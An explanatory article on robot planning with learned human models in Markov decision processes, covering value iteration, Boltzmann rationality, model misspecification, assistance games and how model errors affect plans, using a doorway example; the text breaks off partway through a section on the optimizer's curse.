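# Planning with a learned human model in a Markov decision process

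## Markov decision processes, value iteration and models of people

Planning with a learned human model is a way to choose a machine's actions when the result also depends on what a person does. The machine builds a model of how the person acts, from recorded behaviour or from assumptions about what people want, then computes the plan that would earn the most reward if the model were right. The mathematics comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, which dates from the 1950s and developed through work on factories and inventories.

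A delivery robot and a person approach the same doorway from opposite sides, and only one of them can fit through at a time. At each moment, each can go forward or wait. The robot does best to go ahead if the person tends to give way, and to wait if the person tends to push on. A standard algorithm will find the best plan for either kind of person, but somebody has to specify how the person tends to behave.

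### The decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a series of choices whose outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition for a finite problem. It has these parts:

- States, written $s$. A state records whatever matters for what happens next. At the doorway it might hold the positions of the robot and the person.
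- Actions, written $a$. The robot can go forward or wait.
- Transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s,a)$: the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- A reward, $r(s,a)$: a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. The robot's designer might reward progress and penalise collisions.
- A discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps off counts for about 35% of an immediate one.

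The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Earlier events matter only to the extent that the current state records them.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Planning with policies goes back to Bellman (1954), who observed in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* that comparing all possible sequences of decisions is hopeless when chance is involved. It is enough to know what to do in the current state.

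The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it earns on average from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{average of } \left( r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a run that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The average is over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. Every finite discounted MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

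### Value iteration

Bellman's principle of optimality says that, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that results. Write $V^*$ for the value of an optimal policy. The principle then becomes the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

The unknown $V^*$ stands on both sides. Value iteration deals with this by guessing and then correcting the guess:

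1. Set $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state.
2. For every state, put the current guess $V_k$ into the right-hand side and call the result $V_{k+1}(s)$. One pass through all the states is a sweep.
3. Repeat until a sweep changes the values by less than some small tolerance.
4. In each state, choose the action that attains the maximum.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a small example of value iteration that can be worked by hand. An agent in a column of three cells, with an exit at each end, can move up or down. Reaching the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and all other moves earn 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first sweep gives the bottom cell a value of 1 and leaves the others at 0. The second sweep gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the top cell 0.81. Further sweeps change nothing, and the resulting policy is to move down from every cell.

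Most problems do not settle exactly after three sweeps, but they all settle. Take any two guesses, $V$ and $V'$, and let $d$ be the largest gap between them in any state. Put both through one sweep. For a given state and action the reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels, and the two averages over next states differ by at most $d$. Discounting cuts that to $\gamma d$. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every entry, so do their largest entries. With $\mathcal{T}$ for one sweep,

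$$\max_s \left|(\mathcal{T}V)(s) - (\mathcal{T}V')(s)\right| \le \gamma \max_s \left|V(s) - V'(s)\right|$$

Now let $V'$ be $V^*$. A sweep leaves $V^*$ unchanged, since $V^*$ solves the Bellman equation. So each sweep multiplies the worst error in the current guess by at most $\gamma$, and after $k$ sweeps the worst error is at most $\gamma^k$ times its original value.

Value iteration therefore reaches an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log(\text{initial error}/\varepsilon)$ sweeps, as Chi and colleagues show. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target accuracy is 0.01, the bound is about 70 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 920 at $\gamma = 0.99$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the calculation converges more slowly for more patient agents, meaning those that care more about the distant future.

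None of this shows whether $P$ is true, because the transition probabilities are an input and no step of the algorithm compares them with the world. Suppose a wiring fault makes Murphy's agent move up whenever it tries to move down. Value iteration on the old probabilities still returns 1, 0.9 and 0.81 and still recommends going down, so the agent now leaves by the wrong exit every time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that value iteration and a related algorithm, policy iteration, "require a known model". *CertRL* (2020) presents a convergence proof for value iteration that has been checked by computer in the proof assistant Coq, but this theorem is also about the process supplied as input.

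This demand was tolerable for the problems that first motivated the theory. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, considered a factory machine that wears out. The probabilities of a breakdown or a defective item depend on how many items the machine has made since its last inspection, and the owner must decide when to inspect it and when to replace parts. Bellman took those probabilities as given, and a factory with good maintenance records could plausibly estimate them. At the doorway, the chance that the robot gets through depends on what the person decides to do, so $P$ already includes assumptions about how the person decides.

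### Two kinds of human model

The human policy, $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$, gives the probability that the real person takes action $a_H$ in state $s$. The machine has only an estimate of this policy, the human model $\hat\pi_H$, which somebody has fitted to data or assumed.

The direct way to get a human model is to record what people do and fit a predictor to the records. With few states, counting is enough. If the person gave way in 7 of 10 encounters, the model gives a 70% chance of giving way. With many states, a neural network replaces the table of counts. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) call this the "black-box" approach in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, a study of human-robot interaction. In their driving task, the network receives the recent movements of both cars, their current state and the robot's plan, and it predicts what the human driver will do without assuming anything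 about why.

The alternative is to treat the person as somebody who wants something. The modeller writes down a reward function for the person, usually with unknown weights, and looks for the weights that best explain the recorded behaviour. Swamy and colleagues call this a "theory of mind". Since people do not always do what is best for them, the model needs room for mistakes, and the usual way to make room is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write it in this form:

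$$\hat\pi_H(a_H \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_H(s,a_H)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_H(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_H(s,a_H)$ is the total reward, under the person's own reward function, of taking action $a_H$ now and acting well afterwards. In the running example, a small drone flies through a room where someone is walking to a known spot. The walker's reward is minus the distance walked, so $Q_H$ is minus the sum of the next step's length and the remaining straight-line distance to the goal. The model therefore assigns high probability to steps towards the goal and low probability to steps away from it.

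The coefficient $\beta$ sets how sharply the person's choices follow the reward. Suppose that waiting at the door is worth one unit more to the person than pushing on. The model gives a 50% chance of waiting at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$, and more than 99% at $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the modelled person becomes a perfect optimiser. The value of $\beta$ means little until the units of reward are fixed, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the predictions unchanged. People usually read $\beta$ as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues prefer to treat it as a measure of how well the model explains the person. This seems safer, since someone walking sensibly around a spill that the robot cannot detect will look irrational under the robot's model.

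*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the exponential in the formula to mathematical psychology. Luce's choice axiom implies that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its desirability, and making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds two other justifications. The formula is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution that fits certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent that must spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper still urges researchers to look for alternatives, arguing that inferring what people value requires richer accounts of their limits. One problem is that the formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas a person with a false belief or a bad habit may make the same serious mistake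 every time.

A more specific flaw is that the Boltzmann model treats nearly identical options as separate choices. If there are two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two more routes on the right that barely differ from the existing one lowers the probability of going left to a quarter. Bobu and colleagues tested this with online participants. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. When there were three on the right, 41% chose the left, compared with the model's prediction of 23%. Only 37 people saw the second version, so the 41% is rough, but the gap from the prediction was statistically significant. Changing $\beta$ would not help, because it cancels out of the formula when all the routes are equally good.

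Where $\beta$ does matter, overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) examines how using the wrong $\beta$ affects a robot's inference of a person's reward. If $\beta$ is too high, the robot treats the person's mistakes as evidence of what they want and becomes overconfident in the wrong reward. A low $\beta$ makes the robot more cautious and does little harm even when the person acts optimally.

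### Three separate faults

Planning with a learned human model involves two distinct decision processes, one containing the real person and the other containing the model. The planner works only on the second. Lobel and Parr (2024) note in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that an agent with the true model can compute values exactly, but a model learned from finite data is generally imperfect. A plan can perform worse than expected for any of three reasons, which require different remedies.

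Estimation error comes from having too little data. If the robot has watched ten encounters and the person gave way in seven, the figure of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. After a thousand encounters the standard error is about 1.4. Chi and colleagues give the corresponding result for whole plans. Suppose one estimates every transition probability by counting and plans on the estimates. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, one needs on the order of

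$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

observations, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. Halving the tolerable loss takes four times the data. The result assumes that one can sample any action in any state as often as one likes, which is reasonable for a simulator and much less so for a person in a doorway.

More data does not fix misspecification, which occurs when the family of behaviours a model can represent does not include the real human policy. Suppose a person always gives way when their hands are free and always pushes on when carrying boxes, but the robot's model records only positions. If the person's hands are free in seven encounters out of ten, the model's estimate of the probability that they give way will settle at 70% as data accumulates, although the true probability in each encounter is either 0% or 100%. Swamy and colleagues expect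 models that treat people as reward-seekers to usually be misspecified, since real people will not act exactly as any setting of the reward weights predicts. A flexible network is less prone to misspecification but needs more data.

A robot can track its uncertainty about what a person wants and still fail to detect that its model lacks the right hypothesis. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner pushes its arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. The robot's model does not include height above the table among the things a person might care about. Bayesian updating divides a total probability of one among the hypotheses in the model, so a hypothesis that explains the pushes badly can still end up with nearly all of it if the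 others explain them worse. Bobu and colleagues propose checking how well the best hypothesis explains the person's behavior, though they concede that a robot may still mistake a missing hypothesis for a little noise in the person's movements.

Planner error arises when the algorithm fails to find the best policy even for the model. Value iteration avoids it on small problems, but the number of states grows quickly. The positions of two parties on a floor of 100 squares make 10,000 states, and adding ten speeds and ten headings for each party makes 100 million, so practical planners approximate. The driving study by Swamy and colleagues used a planner that planned only a limited distance ahead and improved its plan by local search. Local search can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better.

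Planner error is the only one of the three that an engineer can measure without a person present. If one more sweep of value iteration would change no state's value by more than $\delta$, then by the argument about shrinking gaps, the current values are within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal values for the model. Measuring the other two requires data on the real person's behaviour.

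## How a human model becomes part of the environment

At the doorway, what happens next depends on both the robot's action and the person's. A two-agent decision process represents the two actions separately. Its transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s,a,h)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ when the robot takes action $a$ and the person takes action $h$ (written $a_H$ in the Boltzmann formula) in state $s$. Its reward is $r(s,a,h)$. Game theorists call this a stochastic game.

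An engineer can often work out $P(s' \mid s,a,h)$ from physics and the rules of the task, because the machine's action $a$ and the human's action $h$ are both given. But the machine does not control $h$, so planning also requires a human policy to predict it.

### Averaging over the person's choices

The machine can average over $h$, weighting each action by its probability under the human policy $\pi_H(h \mid s)$. It does this for transitions and for rewards:

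$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_h \pi_H(h \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,h)$$

$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_h \pi_H(h \mid s)\, r(s,a,h)$$

The states, the machine's actions and the discount factor do not change. The result is the induced MDP, an ordinary decision process with one agent. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the same construction for any number of other agents. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) also uses the term, and describes fixing the other players' strategies and absorbing their behaviour into the environment.

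Suppose the person gives way 70% of the time. The robot gets a reward of 10 for getting through, −10 for a collision and −1 each time it waits. If it waits while the person pushes on, the doorway is then clear and the robot gets through on the next step.

| Robot | Person | Probability | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Gives way | 0.7 | 10 | Robot through (end) |
| Go | Pushes on | 0.3 | −10 | Both at doorway |
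| Wait | Gives way | 0.7 | −1 | Both at doorway |
| Wait | Pushes on | 0.3 | −1 | Doorway clear |

Averaging over the person merges these four rows into two:

| Robot | Average reward | Robot through | Both at doorway | Doorway clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The person has disappeared from the table, and value iteration can run on what is left. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V$ for the value of standing at the doorway, the Bellman equation is

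$$V = \max\{\,4 + 0.27V,\;\; 1.7 + 0.63V\,\}$$

The first entry is for going and the second for waiting. The solution is $V \approx 5.48$, and the robot should go. If the person gave way only 30% of the time, the same calculation would give $V \approx 7.26$, and the robot should wait.

In the table, both parties choose at once. If the person sees the robot's move first, the weights become $\pi_H(h \mid s,a)$ and nothing else changes. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a software assistant's transition function as including the user's reaction to what the assistant does.

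In large problems, researchers draw $h$ from the human model many times instead of writing out the sums, which gives the same averages as the formulas. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) puts a learned human model inside the simulator of a cooking game. The simulator picks the partner's action at every step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains against the result. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses no human model. It treats the transition function, which already includes the person's behaviour, as unknown and has the assistant learn by trial, but the trials need a person or a stand-in for one.

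### Why the optimal plan is a best response

A best response to a human policy is a machine policy that maximizes expected reward when the person follows the human policy. Any optimal policy of the induced MDP is a best response.

Fix a machine policy $\pi$. Its value in the two-agent process satisfies

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_h \pi_H(h \mid s)\Big[ r(s,a,h) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,h)\, V(s') \Big]$$

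Carry the sum over $h$ inside the bracket. The reward becomes $\bar r(s,a)$ and the transition probability becomes $\bar P(s' \mid s,a)$:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

This is the equation for the value of $\pi$ in the induced MDP. It has only one solution, by the same shrinking-gap argument that shows value iteration converges. So every machine policy has the same value in the induced MDP as it has when the machine acts alongside the person, and the same policies are optimal in both settings.

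The machine gains nothing by remembering the past. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) shows that no strategy, even one that uses the whole history, beats the best policy that looks only at the current state.

The induced MDP preserves the expected total reward, but not necessarily the spread of outcomes. A collision carries a penalty of 10 and also leaves both parties at the doorway. The induced MDP records the average reward separately from the probability of each next state, so it loses the information that these two effects occur together. A designer who cared about that spread would need the joint distribution of reward and next state.

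The proof needs three things of the person:

- **Their choice depends only on the current state.** Otherwise $\pi_H(h \mid s)$ is not a single number that can go into the sum.
- **Their rule does not change over time.** Otherwise $\bar P$ and $\bar r$ change too, and one Bellman equation no longer describes the problem.
- **Their rule does not depend on the machine's policy.** The proof compares all machine policies against one $\pi_H$. If a new machine policy brings a new human policy with it, each candidate has its own induced MDP.

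A person who slows down because the robot is advancing meets all of these conditions, since they are reacting to the state. A person who no longer slows down because they have heard that the robot always yields is reacting to the robot's policy, and that case needs different methods. Garrido-Merchán says that the reduction is exact for frozen partners and that its hypothesis fails whenever everybody is learning at once.

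The algebra does not depend on $\pi_H$ being the real person's policy, so every step still holds when the human model $\hat\pi_H$ replaces it. The optimal plan is then a best response to the model.

### Enlarging the state

People have memories, so their choices rarely depend only on everyone's current position. Adding the missing information to the state can often fix this.

Suppose the robot meets the same person at the doorway every morning, and the person gives way if the robot waited last time and pushes on if it went ahead. Each meeting is one step, with the rewards used above. If the robot chose at random while it gathered its records, the person gives way half the time in those records. A model without memory therefore predicts an average reward of 0 for going and −1 for waiting, so the robot goes every morning. After the first morning, the person always pushes on, and each meeting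 gives a reward of −10.

If the state also includes what the robot did last time, the person's choice becomes certain in every state, and value iteration finds the right plan, which is to wait one morning and go the next. That plan earns 4.5 per meeting on average.

Zhu and Lin prove more generally that if the other agents base their choices on the last $K$ steps, the machine can enlarge the state to include those steps, and its best response needs to look back no further than they do. The number of states grows quickly, however. With 10,000 states and two actions for each party, remembering one full step multiplies the number of states by 40,000. In practice a designer would add a summary of the past instead, as in the doorway example, and would have to guess correctly which part of the past matters.

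Adding information to the state can also handle some kinds of change over time. A warehouse worker who slows down through a shift may follow a fixed rule that depends on both positions and hours worked, though not on positions alone. The state then includes the hours worked, and the transition probabilities describe how they increase. The behavior of a person who learns from experience can also be a fixed function of a longer history, though that history may be far too long to use.

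### Hidden traits and hidden goals

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot decides whether to ask its human supervisor for help. The state consists of the supervisor's trust (low or high), their experience with the robot (bad or good) and the complexity of the task (low or high). The robot observes experience and complexity, but has to infer trust from the supervisor's actions. A human model learned from data gives the probabilities of changes in trust and of the supervisor's actions at each level of trust.

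This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the machine sees only part of the state. The machine keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden part, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. It can then plan as before, using its belief in place of the hidden part of the state. But beliefs are continuous, so value iteration can no longer list every state in a table.

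Ignoring a hidden trait can lead to poor results even when the averages are right. Suppose that in the single encounter at the doorway, 70% of people always give way and 30% always push on. A model that averages over people predicts that the person gives way 70% of the time, so it produces the same induced MDP as before, with the same plan to keep going and the same predicted value of 5.48. That plan earns 10 against someone who always gives way, but against someone who always pushes on, it leads to a collision at every step, for a total of −100. The plan's true average value is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 100 = -23$.

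A robot that tracks its belief about the person would do better to wait once and watch. Either the person walks through and leaves the doorway clear, or they hold back, which shows that they are someone who gives way, and the robot can go. The robot earns 8 in both cases. Zhu and Lin show that facing a mixture of fixed strategies is not, in general, equivalent to facing one person who randomises at every step, and that no fixed length of memory is always enough for a best response to the mixture.

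The person's goal is usually the hidden trait that matters most to an assistant. An assistance game is a two-agent decision process in which both parties receive the same reward, $r(s,a,h;\theta)$, but only the person knows the goal $\theta$. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied an early form, in which an assistant watches someone cook or look for a folder on a computer and tries to save them effort. The person follows a fixed policy $\pi_H(h \mid s,\theta)$, which need not be a good one.

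If the assistant knew $\theta$, it could average over $h$ and solve an induced MDP. With $\theta$ hidden, there is one induced MDP for each possible goal, and the assistant is inside one of them without knowing which. That makes a POMDP whose only hidden part is the goal. The person's actions are the evidence:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(h \mid s,\theta)$$

Here $b$ is the belief before the person acts and $b'$ is the belief afterwards. If the goal also affects the transitions, the formula also includes the transition probabilities. An optimal policy for this POMDP is a best response to the fixed human policy. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020) and applies it to a building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

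Fixing the human policy makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late, which they concede is unlike an assistant's usual job.

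Without a fixed human policy, the planner has to choose the person's strategy and the machine's together. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that finding the best pair is NEXP-hard when both sides may see only part of the world, so no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. Gori and colleagues list a known human policy among the assumptions that make such games tractable. They also warn that modelling the assistant as the only agent prevents it from adapting to strategic users, such as someone who takes an action only to teach it.

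### One model, two jobs

In an assistance game, the machine uses its human model both to predict what the person will do and to infer the goal from the person's past actions. The same function $\hat\pi_H(h \mid s,\theta)$ appears in the transition probabilities and in the belief update. An error in it may therefore lead the machine to infer the wrong goal, and may also make it mispredict the person's actions even when it has the right goal.

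Du and colleagues measured how often a robot's help fails when its list of possible goals omits the person's actual goal. In their simulation, heavy blocks trap a person in the middle of a grid, and a robot that can move the blocks tries to infer where the person is heading. When the list held two goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal. When the true goal was missing, the person reached it in 55% of trials. In the failures, the robot pushed a block onto the true goal, and the person stood beside it until time ran out, unable to do anything that would correct the robot's belief. A robot that ignored goals and tried to keep as many places as possible within the person's reach succeeded every time, though the person took more steps.

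A machine can misread people even when its list of goals is complete. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) considers a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person takes a good route, so if grass is allowed and both routes are equally good, they choose the pavement half the time. A pedagogic person wants to teach the robot, so they walk on the grass whenever it is allowed.

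Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. Starting from even odds that grass is forbidden, a literal robot, which assumes a literal person, raises the probability to two thirds, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes a teacher, becomes certain. They reach different conclusions from the same action because their models predict different actions for a person who is allowed on the grass.

Which assumption is safer if the robot may be wrong? Milli and Dragan prove that it is the literal one, in any game where both sides share a payoff. Write $U_{TL}$ for the payoff when a teacher meets a literal robot, $U_{LP}$ for the payoff when a literal person meets a pedagogic robot, and so on, with the person's letter first. Then

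$$U_{TP} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The pedagogic robot is a best response to a teacher, so $U_{TP} \ge U_{TL}$. A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, so $U_{TL} \ge U_{LL}$. The literal robot is a best response to a literal person, so $U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$. The last two inequalities give $U_{TL} \ge U_{LP}$, which means that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

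They then tried both robots on data from 60 online participants in an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or carry a penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions, and the robot had to guess the right one from the participant's route. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that the learner's points would be added to theirs.

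The literal robot inferred the reward more accurately in both groups. Its lead was not statistically significant among the people who were trying to teach, but in theory the pedagogic robot should have been more accurate there, and it was when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers. The result is partly explained by real teachers being inconsistent, since the pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still above the literal robot's, so the real participants must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too.

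The pedagogic robot's guesses did not improve when it used a blend of the two models, even though the blend fitted the teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan show that this can happen because predicting actions depends on the probability a model assigns to each action under the true goal, while inferring the goal depends on how that probability compares across goals. A model can badly underestimate how often people take an action and still infer the goal from it perfectly, provided that people take that action under only one goal. In their constructed example, the model that assigns four times the probability to the observed actions is worse at recovering the goals.

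Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot by arguing that people can steer it more easily. In their example, a person and a robot add one block each to a small stack. Goal A needs both blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal person who wants B may start with either placement, so a robot that expects a literal person treats a block at the side as only weak evidence for A. If that robot initially gives A a probability below one third, the person cannot get A built. A pedagogic robot takes a side block to mean A and a top block to mean B, so a person who knows this can get either goal built.

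The example also shows the risk of using the pedagogic robot. Suppose a quarter of people want A and the robot knows it. The literal robot always builds B, so it satisfies 75% of people whether or not they teach. The pedagogic robot satisfies every teacher but only 62.5% of literal people, because half of those who want B start at the side. It therefore satisfies more people overall if more than a third of them teach. Well over a third of Milli and Dragan's participants fitted the pedagogic model, yet the literal robot did at least as well even among those who had been asked to teach. This suggests that the better choice of robot doesn't depend only on how many people fit the pedagogic model.

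## What a wrong human model does to the optimal plan

A planner computes a best response to the human model, so its plan can do badly with a real person who behaves differently. The lost reward depends less on the size of the model's error than one might expect. A simpler version of the doorway example, small enough to solve by hand, shows why.

### Three errors at the doorway

In this version, if the robot waits, the person always walks through and leaves the doorway clear, so the robot receives a reward of 10 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting has a value of 9. If the robot goes, the person gives way with probability $p$, and the robot receives 10 and the task ends. If the person pushes on, they collide, and the robot receives −10 and is back where it was.

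Let $G$ be the value of going at every attempt. It satisfies

$$G = 10p + (1-p)(-10 + 0.9\,G), \qquad\text{so}\qquad G = \frac{20p - 10}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

Going beats waiting only if $G$ exceeds 9, which requires $p$ to be at least about 0.916. The person has to be very reliable because waiting reduces the robot's return by only one step of discounting. No combination of the two plans, such as going once and then waiting, beats the better of the two.

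Suppose $p$ is 0.95 in the human model. Value iteration starts from zero, and its first sweep gives the doorway a value of $20 \times 0.95 - 10 = 9$. Later sweeps also account for the 5% chance that the robot collides and has to try again, so each new value is 9 plus 0.045 times the old one. The second sweep gives 9.405, the third gives 9.423, and the limit is 9.424. Waiting reaches its final value of 9 on the second sweep, which is less than the value of going, so the plan is to go.

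These sweeps would give the same result if the real person gave way only 60% of the time. The table shows what would happen in that case and in two other combinations of model and person.

| Modelled $p$ | True $p$ | Plan | Promised value | Delivered value | Best possible value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Go | 9.42 | 3.13 | 9 | 5.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Wait | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
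| 0.90 | 0.93 | Wait | 9 | 9 | 9.18 | 0.18 |

The largest error, 40 percentage points, doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The robot waits because its model predicts that the person gives way 70% of the time, and waiting is even more clearly the right choice at the true rate of 30%. The 35-point error loses the robot most of its reward because the predicted and true rates are on opposite sides of the 0.916 threshold. The 3-point error also crosses the threshold and leads to the wrong choice, but the two plans are so close in value there that the robot loses little reward.

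The model affects the result only through the plan it leads to. If the robot wrongly goes, it loses the same amount whether the modelled chance of the person giving way was 92% or 99%, because the value of going depends on how the real person behaves. At this doorway, it is much safer to underestimate people's courtesy than to overestimate it. Wrongly waiting loses at most 1, since waiting is worth 9 and going is worth 10 against someone who always gives way. Wrongly going against someone who never gives way leads to a collision at every step, for a total of −100 and a loss of 109.

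### Why the model need not be correct

If the human model is correct, the planner solves the real problem, so its plan is optimal. A wrong model can also produce an optimal plan, as the 70% model does. An error matters only if it changes the best action in some state that the robot will reach.

How much model error a plan can tolerate depends on its lead over the alternatives. When the modelled probability is 95%, going beats waiting by 0.42, and that lead disappears if the true probability is 3.4 points lower. When the modelled probability is 70%, waiting beats going by 3.5, and it remains the right choice if the true probability is up to 21 points higher or any amount lower.

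*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any two plans over a limited number of steps, the real advantage of one over the other is at least its modelled advantage minus the errors in the two modelled values. A plan that leads by more than those errors combined must really be better. A plan that leads by less may still be better, but the modelled values are not accurate enough to show it. Applying this rule to learned models of small simulated worlds, each with 16 states and four actions, cut harmful changes of plan from 5.1% to 0.3% of 11,520 cases.

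Prediction error alone does not show whether a decision is sound. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another slightly less often, but the model predicts that the second succeeds slightly more than half the time. The planner then picks the wrong action, however small the error. A large error can also be harmless. If the outcome has two parts and only one affects the reward, the model can be wrong about the other part every time and still give every policy its correct value. For example, a robot that always expects a nod from people who always wave has the largest possible prediction error, but it loses no reward if neither gesture affects the task.

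A tiny error in the human model can reverse the ranking of two options only when they are nearly tied, so choosing the worse one for a single step loses little reward. The loss would be larger in a task that repeats the choice many times.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives one way to describe which models are good enough. It uses the Bellman update, which is one sweep of value iteration with the policy held fixed. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of guesses at the values if they produce the same updates for every policy and guess in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and guesses gets the same results from either model. Making the sets larger rules out more models, and if they include every policy and every guess, only the perfectly accurate model is left.

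*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a study of a game-playing system that plans with a learned model, describes a looser condition that compares only final values, not individual updates. A model that gives the right value for every deterministic policy guarantees optimal planning. The 70% model in the doorway example fails this condition, because it puts the value of always going at 5.48 when the true value is −10.8, but its plan is still optimal.

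*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that getting only the optimal value right is too weak a requirement. Two processes can share an optimal value and have no good policies in common. When the person gives way 60% of the time, waiting is best and earns 9. A model that puts the figure at 91.7% has an optimal value of 9.01, which is almost right, but its plan is to go, which earns only 3.13 with the real person.

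Maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting a human model to data, picks the model under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that it can pick a model that is not value equivalent to the truth even when the family of candidate models contains one that is. So when the family is misspecified, the model that best predicts the person is not always the best one to plan with.

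An exact planner with the correct human model finds the best possible plan, so a wrong model can't lead to a better one. With an imperfect planner, a wrong model can lead to a better plan by accident, as Zhu and colleagues note, and wrong predictions happened to help in one simulated driving experiment.

### The optimizer's curse

The plan chosen using the 95% model had a predicted value of 9.42 but an actual value of 3.13 because the model was a bad estimate. But the predicted value of a chosen plan tends to be too high even when the underlying estimates are unbiased.

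Suppose the person really gives way 90% of the time. Going is then worth 8.79, so the robot should wait. But the robot doesn't know the true probability $p$ and estimates it from 20 recorded encounters. It waits if the person gave way in 18 or fewer, since the estimate is then at most 0.90, and goes if the person gave way in 19 or 20. The robot therefore goes 39% of the time, and in those cases its estimate of the value of going averages 9.60, about 0.8 above the true value.

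Across all possible sets of 20 encounters, the estimated value of going averages 8.73, slightly below the true value. But the robot goes only when the estimate is high. When the records happen to make the person look less courteous than they are, the robot waits, so nobody compares the low estimate with a result.

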